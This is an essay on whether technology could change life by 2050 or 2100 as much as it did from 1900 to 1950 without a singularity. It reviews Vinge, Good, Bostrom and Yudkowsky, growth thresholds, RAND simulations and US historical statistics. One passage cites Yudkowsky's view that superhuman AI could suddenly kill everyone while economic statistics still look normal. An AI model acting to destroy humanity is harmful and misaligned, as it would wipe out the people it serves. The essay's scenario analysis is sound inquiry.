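# Could the world of 2050 or 2100 change as much as it did from 1900 to 1950 without a singularity?

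## What the moderate scenario claims and what would count as a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machines, or people altered by technology, surpass human beings in every intellectual respect, after which change becomes too fast or too strange for us to foresee. Writers on the long-term future have argued for decades over whether and when it will happen. They have less often discussed the moderate-change scenario, in which people keep roughly the bodies and minds they have now and still run their own affairs. Technology would still transform daily life about as much as it did from 1900 to 1950, when cars, aircraft, household electricity and antibiotics came into use. How likely this scenario is by 2050 or 2100 depends partly on where it ends and a singularity begins, which is harder to decide than it first appears.

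In the moderate scenario, a woman born in 2026 lives through several waves of new technology by the time she turns 74 in 2100. Software takes over much of the work her parents trained for, she never needs to drive, and a routine treatment cures her of a cancer that would have been fatal a few decades earlier. If world output grows 3% a year, it will be about nine times what it was when she was born. But she ages at about the usual rate, her grandchildren learn about as fast as she did, and people still run the laboratories, firms and governments, with very good tools.

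In the other future, at some point in her life AI systems began designing better AI systems without human help, and each generation took less time to arrive than the one before. Economic output, which had doubled every couple of decades, began doubling every couple of years or faster. Scientists could no longer follow the science. Nobody in 2026 can usefully describe what she is doing in 2100 or say whether she is alive, and some writers define a singularity by this inability to predict what comes after it.

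### Three ideas inside one word

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its modern form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence" and listed four routes to them: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such minds drive progress, they can make still better minds in less time, leading to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he described creatures who "surpass humans in every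 intellectual and creative dimension" and called events after their arrival "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

The word predates Vinge's use of it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of a singularity, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That phrase describes the moderate scenario fairly well, and by Vinge's definition such a world would not have had a singularity, however much new technology it produced.

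Vinge's account combines three claims that can be true or false separately: superhuman minds will exist, progress will then accelerate uncontrollably, and nobody can predict beforehand what will follow.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that superhuman machines would lead to runaway progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process of AI doing the research that produces better AI is now called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) identifies a gap in Good's argument in *The Future of Humanity*. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain may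 take more intelligence than the last one supplied. An explosion follows only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the condition to a nuclear chain reaction, in that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers only half of another, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which levels off at twice the original gain. If each triggers more than one, the total grows until it reaches a physical limit. Superhuman AI could be above or below that threshold.

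In his post, Yudkowsky sorts ideas about the singularity into three schools. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others expect change to accelerate along smooth curves. Vinge describes an "event horizon" beyond which prediction fails. Good and Yudkowsky expect an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky observes that the modest versions of these claims support each other, while the strong versions conflict. For example, forecasting the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the claim that nobody can outguess a superhuman mind and the claim that such a mind would break the trend by speeding it up.

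Unpredictability is a poor criterion for a singularity anyway, because it depends on the forecaster and is common in ordinary history. Few people in 1900 could have described the world of 1950. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on risks from AI, the word "singularity" has been used so inconsistently that AI alignment researchers have mostly dropped it. That leaves Vinge's central idea of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, which he expected to bring changes we can't foresee.

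### What growth of 30% a year would mean

Unlike the other two ideas, runaway growth has an agreed numerical threshold. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Most later work on the question uses that threshold or one close to it.

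Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that earlier growth has enlarged. Over 25 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies output by 1.6, while growth of 30% a year multiplies it by about 700. A household on $50,000 whose income kept pace with the economy would end up with $82,000 a year in the first case and $35 million in the second. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson's shorter introduction to the same work, says that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, and that at 30% it would double every two or three years.

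The definition should exclude recoveries from economic collapse. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and reconstruction raised it to 78 the next year, output would have grown by 30%, but nobody would call that a singularity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) excludes such cases by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which in this example means exceeding 130.

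Explosive growth in this sense is still much milder than a mathematical singularity, which would require hyperbolic growth, where the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. There is also a wide range between the world's usual 3% annual growth and the 30% threshold. At 10% a year, output would rise about elevenfold in 25 years, faster than the world has ever managed over a period that long. A decade or two of such growth would be hard to call moderate, but no definition in the literature sets an exact point at which growth stops being moderate.

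### Bostrom's four families of futures

Bostrom's paper, which he first circulated in 2007, takes a longer view than most growth economics and sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families. In extinction, the species dies out. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls, rebuilds and falls again without end, which takes a strangely well-tuned cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced society and never strong enough to kill everyone. In a plateau, technology levels off, either near today's level or somewhat above it, and the human condition stays as it is. The fourth family is posthumanity. Bostrom counts a future as posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

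- a population above one trillion persons;
- life expectancy above 500 years;
- minds more than two standard deviations beyond the ablest human alive today, in a large share of the population;
- almost total command, for most people most of the time, of what their senses take in;
- psychological suffering as a rare occurrence;
- any other change of comparable magnitude or depth.

He admits that the list is vague and arbitrary, and its last item could cover almost anything. Still, it gives numbers, which most writing on the subject does not. (Later, similar attempts include Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society, and a question about the human condition on the forecasting site Metaculus.) The list also does not require changes to human biology, since a trillion people with bodies and brains like ours would qualify by number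 alone.

A singularity would be an abrupt transition to posthumanity, but Bostrom also describes a gradual one, in which slow growth eventually carries civilisation over the same threshold. He separates the claim that the transition will be sudden from the claim that it will come within a few decades, which believers in the singularity usually make together. The moderate scenario therefore requires more than the absence of a singularity. For example, a world in which lifespans gradually rose to 500 years by 2100 would not be moderate, even if no singularity had occurred.

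Bostrom is most sceptical of the plateau. He finds it implausible that humanity should have reached its final condition just now, after what the historian of technology Vaclav Smil calls the most rapid and profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. A plateau would also break the growth trend. Bostrom calculates that at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Those multiples are on the high side. A sevenfold increase between 2007 and 2050 requires growth of about 4.6% a year, but Bostrom puts world growth over the preceding three decades at about 3% in a shorter entry of the same title for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*. At that rate, the world would be roughly 3.6 times richer by 2050 and 16 times richer by 2100, which is still far from a plateau.

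Technology might instead level off later, at a higher plateau, and Bostrom asks what could keep it there. He sees no physical law that forbids a posthuman condition. Difficulty alone would only delay it, as long as engineers can break the problem into feasible steps. Difficulty would be a permanent barrier only if the technology required systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test them in parts, and such barriers would have to block biotechnology, AI and every other route at once. Humanity could also choose to stop, but every country would have to keep to that choice for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance needed to enforce it might change human life as much as the technology would have.

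These are good arguments against a permanent plateau, but they hardly count against the moderate scenario. Bostrom says he is setting timescales aside. He asks people who doubt the radical technologies whether they mean never, or only not in the next 50 years, or 200, or 10,000. A defender of the moderate scenario can answer that the doubt is about timing. In that scenario technology keeps advancing through 2100, and the world by then is several times richer and full of unfamiliar machines, but it does not yet have anything on Bostrom's list.

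Steady growth limits how long the moderate scenario can last. A commenter under *Dr Jubjub predicts a crisis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that growth of 3% a year for 300 years would make the world about seven thousand times richer, and argued that it couldn't become that rich without technologies disruptive enough to end business as usual. At the same rate, the world would be about nine times richer by 2100, so the moderate scenario is much easier to defend for this century than for the next three.

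One part of Bostrom's case bears on the shorter horizon. His shorter entry rejects a "static view" on which politics, culture and gadgets change while human nature and the basic parameters of life do not. The moderate scenario looks uncomfortably similar, though it allows for much more change in gadgets. Bostrom's main evidence against the static view is the growth trend, which doesn't count against the moderate scenario because that scenario accepts the trend. His other evidence, the prospect of drugs and biological techniques that slow ageing or reshape mood and intellect, does count against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how soon they come.

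### Three tests that can disagree

The definitions so far suggest three ways to tell the moderate scenario from a singularity. The simplest is to check whether output has grown by more than 30% in a year, measured from its previous peak. The second is to ask whether research and major decisions still depend on people, so that progress would stall if they all stopped working. The third is to ask whether human nature has changed, which can be judged by Bostrom's thresholds for lifespan, intellect and suffering. In the moderate scenario, growth stays ordinary, people remain indispensable and human nature doesn't change. In a singularity of the kind Vinge described, people are by definition no longer indispensable, and its advocates usually expect the other two changes as well.

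Growth is the easiest of the three to measure, and governments already publish the figures. Dependence on people is harder to judge, because a board of directors may keep approving plans that its AI systems wrote and that no director understands. An observer would have trouble saying in which year the company stopped depending on people.

A scenario can also meet one test for a singularity but not another. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates the years 2025 to 2045 in two deliberately extreme versions. In "Tool World", AI assists workers and never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain, works without supervision and can copy itself. Growth in Agent World averages 4 to 6% a year, which is fast for a rich country but far below the explosive threshold.

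This is because a superhuman worker still needs a computer to run on. The two factors that mattered most in Sytsma's simulations were how many AI agents a given amount of computing power supports and how much the economy invests in computing. Where agents are scarce, growth stays ordinary, and in about 2% of runs Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World. Where agents make up 90% or more of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reaches at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045. Growth therefore does take off in some runs, which the average doesn't show. Sytsma presents the two worlds as stylised boundaries, not forecasts, and assumes that the AI is safe. Still, the simulations show that 20 years of single-digit growth is consistent with superhuman AI.

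Yudkowsky's mainline view is a grimmer example. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes it in a table of growth scenarios. In his view, the economy grows by 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Whether or not this is likely, the growth test would give no warning of it, because the economic statistics would look moderate until the last day.

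Growth could also explode without any mind more intelligent than a person's. Bostrom describes uploading, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run it on a computer. Copying an upload would take minutes or hours, so the supply of skilled labour could multiply as fast as people could build hardware. Vinge suspected that a dog's mind would gain no human insight from a thousand years of thinking, and he would call a human mind running at high speed only weakly superhuman.

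Human nature could change while machines and economic growth stay ordinary. Bostrom notes that a person who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. A medicine that kept most people at that rate would meet his 500-year condition, even in an economy growing at 2%.

The tests can disagree, so evidence on one of them may not settle the others. A forecast of 3% growth through 2100 is not enough to predict the moderate scenario, because growth might be nearly the same in Agent World. The moderate scenario requires all three conditions to hold at once, so it must be less likely than either "no explosive growth" or "no singularity".

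### Has life changed since Rome?

The test of human nature is the most open to dispute, because people disagree about how much has changed already. A LessWrong user, katydee, raised the issue in November 2013 in a short post about the next century, *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*. In katydee's "new future", some large event, such as a singularity, extinction or massive climate change, permanently alters human experience. In the "business-as-usual future", AI automates more tasks slowly and predictably, society changes only superficially, and later historians see nothing special about the century. Katydee thought that reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on how similar past cases turned out, favoured business as usual, but conceded that this was far from a textbook use of the method.

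Carl Shulman objected in the comments, asking why the post named the development of agriculture as the benchmark for real change but not the Industrial Revolution. Katydee replied that the conditions of life had been more or less the same since the Roman Empire. Shulman answered that since Rome, world population and output per person have each grown about 20-fold, making total wealth some 400 times larger. Shulman added that people live about three times as long, most of them no longer farm, and arithmetic costs less than a trillionth of what it did on an abacus. Shulman then asked whether a cheap and safe drug that kept people in very good spirits would count if none of this was fundamental, and katydee said it certainly would.

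Shulman called this concept of change "a light shade of grue". Grue is a philosopher's invented colour, green up to some date and blue after it, and it stands for any category too artificial to use for prediction. The criticism is right about forecasting. The fact that people still love and grieve gives no information about the pace of AI research or the odds of a nuclear war, so "nothing fundamental has happened in 2,000 years" is no basis for predicting the next hundred. Shulman also noted that "business as usual" can mean either that the state of the world persists or that its rate of change does. After two centuries of industrial growth, these are opposite predictions, because living conditions would stay as they are only if growth collapsed.

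Katydee was still pointing at something real. Another participant in the thread put it better than the original post had, using Charles Darwin, who lost a child to scarlet fever. The grief of losing a child is probably much the same now as it was for Darwin. What has changed, enormously, is how many parents ever feel it. Human emotional equipment has stayed roughly constant while the circumstances that set it off have been transformed, and it is perfectly sensible to ask whether that equipment will stay constant for another century. (Others doubted that even inner life had held so steady. One argued that a medieval peasant could not have imagined a modern city-dweller's life, friendships and love affairs included.)

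The moderate scenario is based on Shulman's view that the changes since 1800 were large and that the sensible default is to expect more of the same. This rules out katydee's picture of a century in which daily life barely changes, but the scenario keeps katydee's view that a change in people themselves would be different in kind.

Whether a mood drug fits the moderate scenario then depends on how much suffering it removes. Bostrom's list includes suffering becoming rare, so katydee's answer is less eccentric than Shulman made it sound. The mistake was to count the drug but exclude wealth, population and lifespan, which can also affect the items on Bostrom's list if they change enough. A better antidepressant that helps a few hundred million patients is comparable to the medicines of the last century and fits the moderate scenario. A drug that most people took and that made suffering rare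 would end the moderate scenario, even if output kept growing at 2% and no machine ever became more intelligent than a person.

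## What changed between 1900 and 1950, and what did not

The moderate scenario uses the years 1900 to 1950 as its standard for large change, so it requires a clear account of how much changed then. The United States has one of the fullest records, and it was not catching up with richer countries. The economist Robert Gordon (2016) writes in *The end of economic growth*, an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, that the country "has carved out the technological frontier for developed nations since the Civil War". Its figures therefore show fairly well what new technology did for the people who got it first.

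### The American record

U.S. income per person rose about 2.4-fold between 1900 and 1950, after inflation. Macmillan's *U.S. Real GDP per Capita*, a textbook table that draws on economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, puts output per person in 2010 at 7.6 times its 1900 level, and a companion table puts 1950 at 31% of the 2010 level. Multiplying the two gives 2.4. Crestmont Research (2025), an investment research firm, reports growth of 1.9% a year over the half-century, which compounds to nearly 2.6-fold. Growth was very uneven, averaging 0.2% a year in the 1930s and 4.2% a year in the 1940s by Crestmont's figures.

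People also lived much longer. CDC's *Life expectancy at birth, age 65, and age 75* gives 47.3 years for an American born in 1900 and 68.2 for one born in 1950, though the 1900 figure covers only ten states and the District of Columbia. Non-white Americans gained the most, from 33.0 years to 60.8, but were still about eight years behind white Americans in 1950. According to the US Census Bureau's *Live Births, Deaths, Infant Deaths, and Maternal Deaths* (2003), the share of babies who died before their first birthday fell from one in ten in 1915, the first year with data, to one in 34 in 1950. The maternal death rate was nearly as high in 1935 as in 1915, then fell by 86% by 1950.

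In 1900, 41% of American workers farmed, with the help of nearly 22 million work animals. By 1945 the share was 16%, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, a 2005 report by Dimitri, Effland and Conklin for the US Department of Agriculture. A different series, in *The changing composition of the workforce in the USA*, starts at 35.3% and falls to 11.9% in 1950, so in both, roughly a quarter of the workforce moved out of farming. According to Gordon, the work week for factory production workers had dropped from 60 hours to 52 by 1920, and unions and New Deal laws cut it to 40 by the end of the 1930s.

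The typical American home of 1900 used little more mechanical energy than one of 1800, according to PBS's *Machines in the Home*. People cooked on iron stoves and read by kerosene or gas. About 3% of households had electric light, according to an estimate by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, reprinted by the Boston Fed. That share rose to 35% in 1920 (Econlife's *Technology and the gender gap*, 2014), 78.7% in 1940 (the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*) and 94% in 1950 (*Living Standards in U.S.*, a newspaper report of the 1950 census). The share with running water rose from 24% in 1890 to about 85% in 1950. The share with mechanical refrigerators rose from 1% in 1920 to 80% in 1950, doubling in the 1940s alone.

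In 1950 about a third of US homes still lacked complete plumbing, which the Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* define as hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet. Only about half had central heating. PBS therefore overstates the change when it writes that nearly all homes had complete bathrooms and central heating by 1950. The Census Bureau classed 60% of farm homes that year as dilapidated or without running water, against 15% of other homes. Electricity had reached the countryside, thanks to a federal programme that began in 1935 and, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*, built more than a third of a mile of line for each customer. Many rural families did not get the other changes credited to 1900–1950 until after 1950.

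Cars spread fastest. The United States had 8,000 of them in 1900, or one for every 10,000 people, and 40 million in 1950, or one for every four, according to the Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). Telephones spread more slowly. Fewer than 10% of families had one in 1900, according to The Atlantic's *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph*. The share fell during the Depression, when many households gave up their telephones, but reached 61.8% by 1950, according to the Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003).

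### What income figures leave out

Income is a poor guide to how much daily life changed. In the 1930s, income per person barely grew, but the share of American homes with a radio rose from 39% to 73% and infant mortality fell by 27%. In the 1940s, income overstated the change in daily life because output statistics count tanks and bombers, which households could not use.

GDP also excludes unpaid work. In the late nineteenth century a family's weekly wash took about seven hours, mostly spent boiling, scrubbing, wringing and carrying, according to Econlife. Lebergott, quoted in the Cafe Hayek blog post *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2022), found that the time housewives spent preparing meals and cleaning fell from six hours a day to one and a half during the twentieth century. He credits appliances and a fall in the share of urban families with boarders, from one in four in 1900 to only 2%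 by 1970.

The figure "2.4 times richer" also has no exact meaning, however carefully statisticians adjust for prices, because many goods of 1950 did not exist in 1900. A millionaire in 1900 had far more money than the average American of 1950, but could not have bought an antibiotic for a child with pneumonia.

The Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's list of what a grandmother born in the 1880s had seen by her death in the 1960s. The list includes electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, the atomic bomb, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Much of this had arrived by 1950, though often only in limited use. Computers were room-sized calculators that a few laboratories owned, and U.S. airlines carried 19 million passengers a year in a country of about 150 million people.

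Antibiotics contributed less to the longer lives of 1950 than people often assume. Tuberculosis killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 46 in 1940, before doctors had any drug that cured it. By 1950, with the first such drugs in use, the rate was 22.5. Most of the decline came before 1940, while cities were building waterworks and sewers and families were moving out of crowded lodgings.

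Politics changed at least as much as technology. Two world wars killed tens of millions of people. The Ottoman, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and German empires fell, and by 1950 India, Pakistan and Indonesia were independent, though European powers still ruled most of Africa. In 1900 New Zealand was almost the only country that let women vote in national elections, but by 1950 most countries that held elections let them vote. By then two governments also had atomic bombs. A future half-century could have as much income growth as this one with far less upheaval, or as much upheaval with hardly any growth.

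### What stayed the same

Between 1900 and 1950, medicine allowed many more people to grow old but did not change how fast they aged. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer children dying. Phil (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, noted that life expectancy at birth rose by 16 years between 1910 and 1950, while life expectancy at age 10 rose by only about eight. A 65-year-old American in 1950 could expect to live another 13.9 years. A very few people lived to 110, as a very few had around 1900.

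The economy also continued to depend on human labour and judgement. As farm jobs disappeared, industry's share of the workforce rose from 27% to 38%, and the share of information workers, such as clerks and teachers, rose from 13% to 31%. Machines took over heavy physical work and left people to steer, repair, sell, teach and decide. Horses and mules had no other work to move into, and their number on American farms fell from 21.6 million in 1900 to 11.6 million in 1945 and 3 million in 1960.

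The period therefore counts as moderate by all three tests for a singularity, even though it included two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons. Growth was never close to 30% a year, nothing important could run without people, and human nature did not change.

### The next fifty years

The figures below compare the two halves of the century on the same indicators. The income figures come from Macmillan, life expectancy from the CDC, the farm share from Dimitri and colleagues, and the rest from the Census Bureau and the other sources already named.

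| United States | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1900 = 100) | 100 | about 237 | 696 |
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 47.3 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 99.9 (1915) | 29.2 | 6.9 |
| Workers in farming | 41% | 16% (1945) | 1.9% |
| Homes with running water | 24% (1890) | about 85% | 99% (1990) |
| Households with a telephone | under 10% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
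| Cars per 1,000 people | 0.1 | 265.6 | 473.6 |
| Airline passengers per year | none | 19.2 million | 666.2 million |

Income grew more from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950, about 2.9-fold compared with 2.4-fold. But life expectancy rose by less than nine years in the later period, after rising by almost 21 in the earlier one, and most of the other changes were smaller too. Few people who have compared the two periods believe the later one was more dramatic, which suggests that income is not a good measure of change.

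Phil thinks his first 49 years brought no change comparable to what his grandfather lived through. His grandfather grew up with a hand pump, an outhouse and a horse-drawn carriage, and lived to fly in a jet and watch men walk on the Moon. But when Phil read a crime novel from 1969, he found that, apart from the prices, it could almost have been set in 2014, because its characters worked nine to five, drove to shopping centres and flew away on holiday. He concedes that the Civil Rights Movement transformed many lives, and that he cannot prove that a first telephone matters more than wireless internet.

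The choice of indicators exaggerates the contrast, because most of them measure the successes of the first half-century. The share of households with electric light was already close to 100% in 1950, so it could hardly rise further. Television, by contrast, spread from 9% of American homes in 1950 to 87% in 1960, and the annual number of airline passengers grew 35-fold between 1950 and 2000. Infant mortality fell by 76% between 1950 and 2000, slightly more than the 71% fall between 1915 and 1950. But the earlier fall saved 71 babies in every thousand, and the later one saved 22. Parents would care more about the number of babies saved, and by that measure the first half-century did achieve more.

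### Gordon's special century

Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that a cluster of great inventions from the late nineteenth century made 1870 to 1970 a "special century". Electricity, the internal combustion engine and piped water changed nearly everything people did, but many of the gains, such as a house getting its first running water, could happen only once. The urban share of Americans rose from 25% to 74% and could not triple again. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a Boeing 707, which flew close to the speed of sound in 1958, and airliners today are no faster.

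Gordon argues that rapid progress since 1970 has been confined to entertainment, communications and information technology, which made up only about 7% of American GDP in 2014. Kitchens, for example, gained little besides the microwave oven. His main statistical evidence is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which has grown since 1970 at barely a third of its 1920 to 1970 rate. Output per hour of work grew 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, compared with 1.8% in the previous fifty years and 1.7% since 1970.

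These figures pose a puzzle for Gordon, because productivity grew no faster in the first half of his special century than it has since 1970. He explains this using the work of the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but factories took almost four decades to gain much from electricity, because engineers had to perfect the machinery and the price of power had to fall. In 1990 David suggested that the gains from computers would be delayed in the same way.

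One objection to Gordon is that the statistics miss much of what people have gained since 1970. A free phone map adds almost nothing to GDP, although it is better than any map sold in 1970. Gordon answers that the statistics missed even more in the earlier period. First Things' *Rise and Fall of Growth* quotes his claim that the inventions which revolutionised living standards "were seldom captured in the standard indexes". The objection works only if the unmeasured share has grown. Counts of deaths and water pipes, which don't depend on price indexes, support Gordon, at least for health and housing, but they don't measure how much the internet is worth.

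Others argue that the later gains are still to come. The economist John Kay (2016) suggests in *The limits to productivity growth are set only by the limits to human inventiveness* that little seems to have happened because so much is yet to come. The Foresight Institute's post accepts that technology has done less for the average person since the 1950s, but argues that science kept advancing while public opposition blocked its use. It says a more adventurous culture could turn this "pent-up knowledge" into sudden progress. The post does not estimate how much progress opposition has prevented, and its main example, advanced nanotechnology, remains unproven.

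David's version has better evidence, because his prediction partly came true. From 1996 to 2004, American productivity grew about twice as fast as it had from 1972 to 1996. That surge ended after eight years, whereas the one that electricity and engines produced lasted for decades. Gordon concludes that computers mattered less. But he was writing in 2016, before the current generation of AI, and an observer of electricity in 1910 could have drawn the same conclusion. Gordon's forecasts have also changed. In a review of his book discussed on the blog Afflictor, the economist Tyler Cowen points out that early this century Gordon expected very healthy growth.

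These gains could happen only once, as Gordon argues, but the same is true of every great improvement. People in 1870 could not repeat the invention of farming or printing, yet they had the special century ahead of them. Gordon's argument is a good reason not to expect the same improvements again, but we can't tell from past improvements such as plumbing whether others of similar size are available.

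A commenter under Phil's post, bxg, suggested asking what a thoughtful person in 1900 would have thought could greatly improve the average life over the next fifty years, and what such a person would say today. Nearly all of bxg's own answers for today involved either raising poor parts of the world to rich-country standards or changing what a human being is. If those were the only large improvements left, rich countries could match the change of 1900 to 1950 only by changing human nature, which the moderate scenario excludes. But bxg admitted that a person in 1900 might have had just as few ideas. Some large improvements would also leave human nature alone, such as machines that do all the housework, cures for most cancers, or a 15-hour working week.

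### How fast incomes would have to grow

Income is an imperfect measure, but it can be used to calculate what a repeat would require. For income to grow by a factor *M* in *T* years, its annual growth rate must be *M*^(1/*T*) − 1. The original 2.4-fold rise took 50 years, which is about 1.8% a year. Repeating it would require 3.7% a year over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, or 1.2% a year over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. A 2.3-fold rise would require 3.5% or 1.1%, and Crestmont's 2.6-fold rise would require 4.1% or 1.3%, so the choice of estimate makes little difference.

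Growth of 3.7% a year would be extraordinary for the United States. *U.S. Economic Growth*, a table of official data, shows that income per person grew by an average of 1.96% a year from 1947 to 2025. The best decade in that period was 1961 to 1970, at 2.96%, and the country would have to beat that rate for 24 years in a row. Only the 1940s were faster, and they began with an economy still recovering from the Depression. But 3.7% is still far below explosive growth, so a country could achieve it without coming close to a singularity by the growth test.

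Matching that rise by 2100 would be easy by comparison. From 2007 to 2025, a period that includes a financial crisis and a pandemic, American income per person grew only 1.21% a year. If that pace continued until 2100, income would still rise 2.4-fold. At the longer-run average of 1.96%, income would reach that level around 2071 and be about 4.2 times today's level by 2100. Both projections assume that growth stays steady.

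The 2050 target looks less extreme when measured from 2000, because the comparison is then between two fifty-year periods. By Crestmont's figures, American income per person has grown 1.4% a year since 2000, to about 1.4 times its level that year. To complete a 2.4-fold rise by 2050, it would have to grow a little over 2% a year from now on, slightly above the post-war average. It is therefore fairly ordinary to predict that income in 2050 will differ from income in 2000 as much as 1950 did from 1900, but bold to predict that much change from today.

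Other changes would be harder to match. American life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2019, and adding the 21 years that Americans gained between 1900 and 1950 would bring it to almost 100. Saving more children can't achieve that, because so few now die. Older people would have to live much longer, probably in part by ageing more slowly, which might be hard to reconcile with the moderate scenario's assumption that bodies stay much as they are. Farming can't release another quarter of the workforce when it employs only about 2%, but it is easy to imagine an equivalent upheaval in which one worker in four leaves today's occupations for different ones.

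### Other countries had different half-centuries

The dates 1900 and 1950 suit the history of the United States better than that of most other countries. Free Range Statistics' *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) charts income per person for nine countries, using data from the Maddison Project. The Second World War raised output in the United States but cut it in Denmark and, catastrophically, in Japan. Britain recovered badly from the First World War. India's growth became significant only after independence in 1947 and sped up from the 1980s, and China's really began with the economic reforms of the 1970s. Infant survival in the less developed countries also improved late, with almost all of the gain coming after the Second World War, according to the encyclopedia entry *Infant Mortality*.

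The evidence for a global comparison is also weaker. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), which publishes the Maddison Project's estimates, reports that sub-Saharan Africa has no official statistics covering all of GDP before 1950. China's official growth rates since 1950 are so high that working backwards from today's income puts incomes in the early 1950s well below subsistence. The project now uses lower growth rates from the economist Harry Wu, which imply a higher, more plausible income in 1950. A revision that large to one country's figures can noticeably change the world average, so any single figure for global growth between 1900 and 1950 is approximate.

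Poor countries can also change faster than the leading one by adopting what others have already invented. Western Europe and Japan largely caught up with the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, as Gordon notes, and several Asian economies kept up growth far above 3.7% for decades. A village that gets piped water, reliable electricity, vaccines and smartphones between now and 2050 will have changed as much as an American farm did between 1900 and 1950, even if nobody invents anything new. An American family already has all of these, so it would need things that hardly anyone has today for its life to change as much by 2050.

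## The long record of economic growth: steady or accelerating

Economic history can support a forecast of either steady or accelerating growth, depending on how far back the forecaster looks. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, through two world wars and the Depression, without settling into a faster pace. If that rate continues to 2100, it produces the economy of the moderate scenario. Over the past ten thousand years, though, growth has sped up enormously. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy puts the growth of world output at no more than 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, about 0.3% in 1400 and about 3% in 1900. The first tenfold increase took some 6,000 years and the second a few hundred. If that pattern continues, growth will reach 30% a year within a few decades.

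### One equation for both histories

One equation covers both steady exponential growth and hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, t is time in years and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b, so b measures how strongly the size of the economy affects how fast it grows. If b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and output is finite at every date. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy grows.

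To find out where that leads, rewrite the equation as Y^−(1+b) dY = a dt and integrate, starting from today's output Y₀ and today's growth rate g₀:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − b·g₀·t)^(1/b)

The bracket reaches zero after 1/(b × g₀) years, when output becomes infinite. With growth of 2% today, this takes 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years if b = 1 and 100 years if b = 0.5. Before then, the growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 − b·g₀·t), which gives the following figures for an economy that grows at 2% in 2026.

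| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Growth rate in 2050 | 2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Growth rate in 2070 | 2% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Growth rate in 2100 | 2% | 7.7% | none |
| Growth passes 30% | never | 2119 | 2073 |
| Output becomes infinite | never | 2126 | 2076 |

No real economy can produce infinite output, so the last row gives only the date by which the equation must have failed. The rows for 2050 are more useful. Most of the rise in a hyperbola comes near the end, so an economy 26 years from the predicted infinity might still show strong but ordinary growth. Moderate growth in 2050 would therefore be fairly weak evidence that growth will be moderate in 2100.

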